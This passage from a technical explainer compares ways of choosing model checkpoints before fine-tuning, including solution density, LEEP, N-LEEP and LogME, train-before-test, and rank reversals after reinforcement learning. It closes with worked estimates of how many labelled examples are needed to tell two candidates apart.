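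Solution density is not label-free, because finding out whether a copy has improved requires a scored task. It is also an awkward measure of quality. It counts improvements over the checkpoint's own score, so a density near zero can mean that the checkpoint is either very poor or excellent. Gan and Isola show this with small networks that predict the next value of a curve and are tested on a straight line. An untrained network had no good solutions nearby, and a network trained on many kinds of curve had plenty. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so noise could not improve it.

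It is also unclear whether the density reflects anything special about the weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) describes variants made by adding a fixed random bias to a model's logits, leaving the model itself unchanged. Selecting the best variants on a small validation set and letting them vote matched the gains from noisy weights, and in some settings exceeded them. The paper's explanation is that noise makes the answers more varied and selection then keeps the useful variants. If that is right, a high density shows that small changes in output can raise a score, but not how well the checkpoint will learn from gradients.

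### Scores that use target labels

Someone with labelled examples of the new task can use a transferability score to compare candidates without fine-tuning them. LEEP, which Cuong Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2020, works for checkpoints that are already classifiers:

1. Run the checkpoint on the labelled images and record the probability it gives to each of its original classes.
2. Calculate how often each new label goes with each original class.
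3. Use these frequencies to translate the original probabilities into probabilities for the new labels.
4. Average the logarithm of the probability that each image's correct label receives.

Suppose the new task has two images of cats and two of dogs, and the checkpoint's original classes are "feline" and "canine". If the checkpoint assigns 90% probability to the appropriate class for every image, the estimated probability of the label "cat" given "feline" is 0.9, and likewise for "dog" given "canine". Each correct label then receives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so LEEP is ln 0.82 ≈ −0.20. If the checkpoint instead assigns 50% to both classes, LEEP is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, which is lower and therefore worse.

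Many self-supervised checkpoints have no classes, so N-LEEP replaces the original classes with clusters of the checkpoint's features and then follows the same steps as LEEP. LogME fits a linear model from the features to the labels and averages the probability of the labels over all possible linear weights. The score is the logarithm of this average, which is a marginal likelihood, so it amounts to a free energy with the sign reversed. Unlike the score of Munn and Wei, LogME uses the real target labels, but it keeps the features fixed and so cannot measure how much fine-tuning would improve them.

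Scores that use target labels can still rank checkpoints poorly. Singh and colleagues found that a fixed ranking, based mostly on model size, beat all such scores on the standard vision benchmark.

### Fine-tuning every candidate before comparing

A user with enough compute can skip the prediction and briefly fine-tune every candidate. Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt tested this approach, which they call train-before-test, on 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. They gave every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training data before comparing the results. The resulting rankings agreed much better from one benchmark to another than rankings of the unmodified models did.

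They also found that perplexity before fine-tuning predicted performance afterwards, which seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues. Model size probably explains the difference, because the 61 models vary widely in size, and larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and better results. The 50 versions in Zeng and colleagues' study were all the same size.

Brief fine-tuning is a good test if the user plans no further training, but it can mislead otherwise. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued training one partly pretrained model in six ways that differed only in the last 500 million tokens. After identical fine-tuning, the six models scored within about one point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general ability. After the same further training, their results differed greatly, whether that training used pairs of preferred and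 rejected answers or reinforcement learning.

Checkpoint rankings can even reverse after further training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a Qwen coding model for between 1 and 5.8 epochs and then applied reinforcement learning. Longer fine-tuning led to worse final results, with the share of problems solved in ten attempts falling from 0.806 to 0.481. Models with higher accuracy before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it.

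They attribute this to the way the training learns from differences between attempts at the same problem. If a model makes g attempts, each with probability p of success, the variance of the learning signal is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g. With eight attempts, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 but only 0.009 when p is 0.01. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, its attempts mostly all succeed or all fail, and it has little to learn from. The variety of answers can be measured without labels, so low variety may be a useful warning before reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, also warn that high scores after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to the results of later reinforcement learning.

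An earlier pretraining checkpoint is sometimes a better starting point for fine-tuning than the final one. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens did better on hard science questions after training on mathematics than both the checkpoint at 4.9 trillion and the final one. The researchers found it with a small suite of scored tests, not a label-free score.

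### When a few labels are the better investment

A sample of labelled test examples often settles the choice more cheaply than a complicated score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives 4 percentage points with 100 examples and 2 points with 400. Comparing two fine-tuned models on the same examples is more precise, because only the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If there are 10 such examples in every 100, choosing the better model takes roughly this many labels:

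| True gap in accuracy | To be right 75% of the time | To be right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 15 | 70 |
| 2 points | 110 | 670 |
| 1 point | 450 | 2,700 |

Zeng and colleagues' learned predictor picked the better checkpoint in about 75% of pairs, after 30 fine-tuning runs. When two candidates differ by 6 points, choosing between them with 15 labelled test examples is just as accurate. When they differ by 1 point, many more labels are needed, but the predictor was little better than guessing on the closest pairs, and a wrong choice loses only that one point. A label-free score makes most sense when fine-tuning is the main expense, because test labels do not reduce the number of candidates to fine-tune.

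More labels also help only a little when the candidates are checkpoints of one fine-tuning run. Chang and colleagues found that choosing by accuracy on about 300 mathematics questions instead of 32 led to a checkpoint that was 0.32 points better. On commonsense questions, going from 32 to 1,024 gained 0.87 points. Even with 1,024 labels, the chosen checkpoint was only 0.09 points better than the run's last checkpoint, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22.
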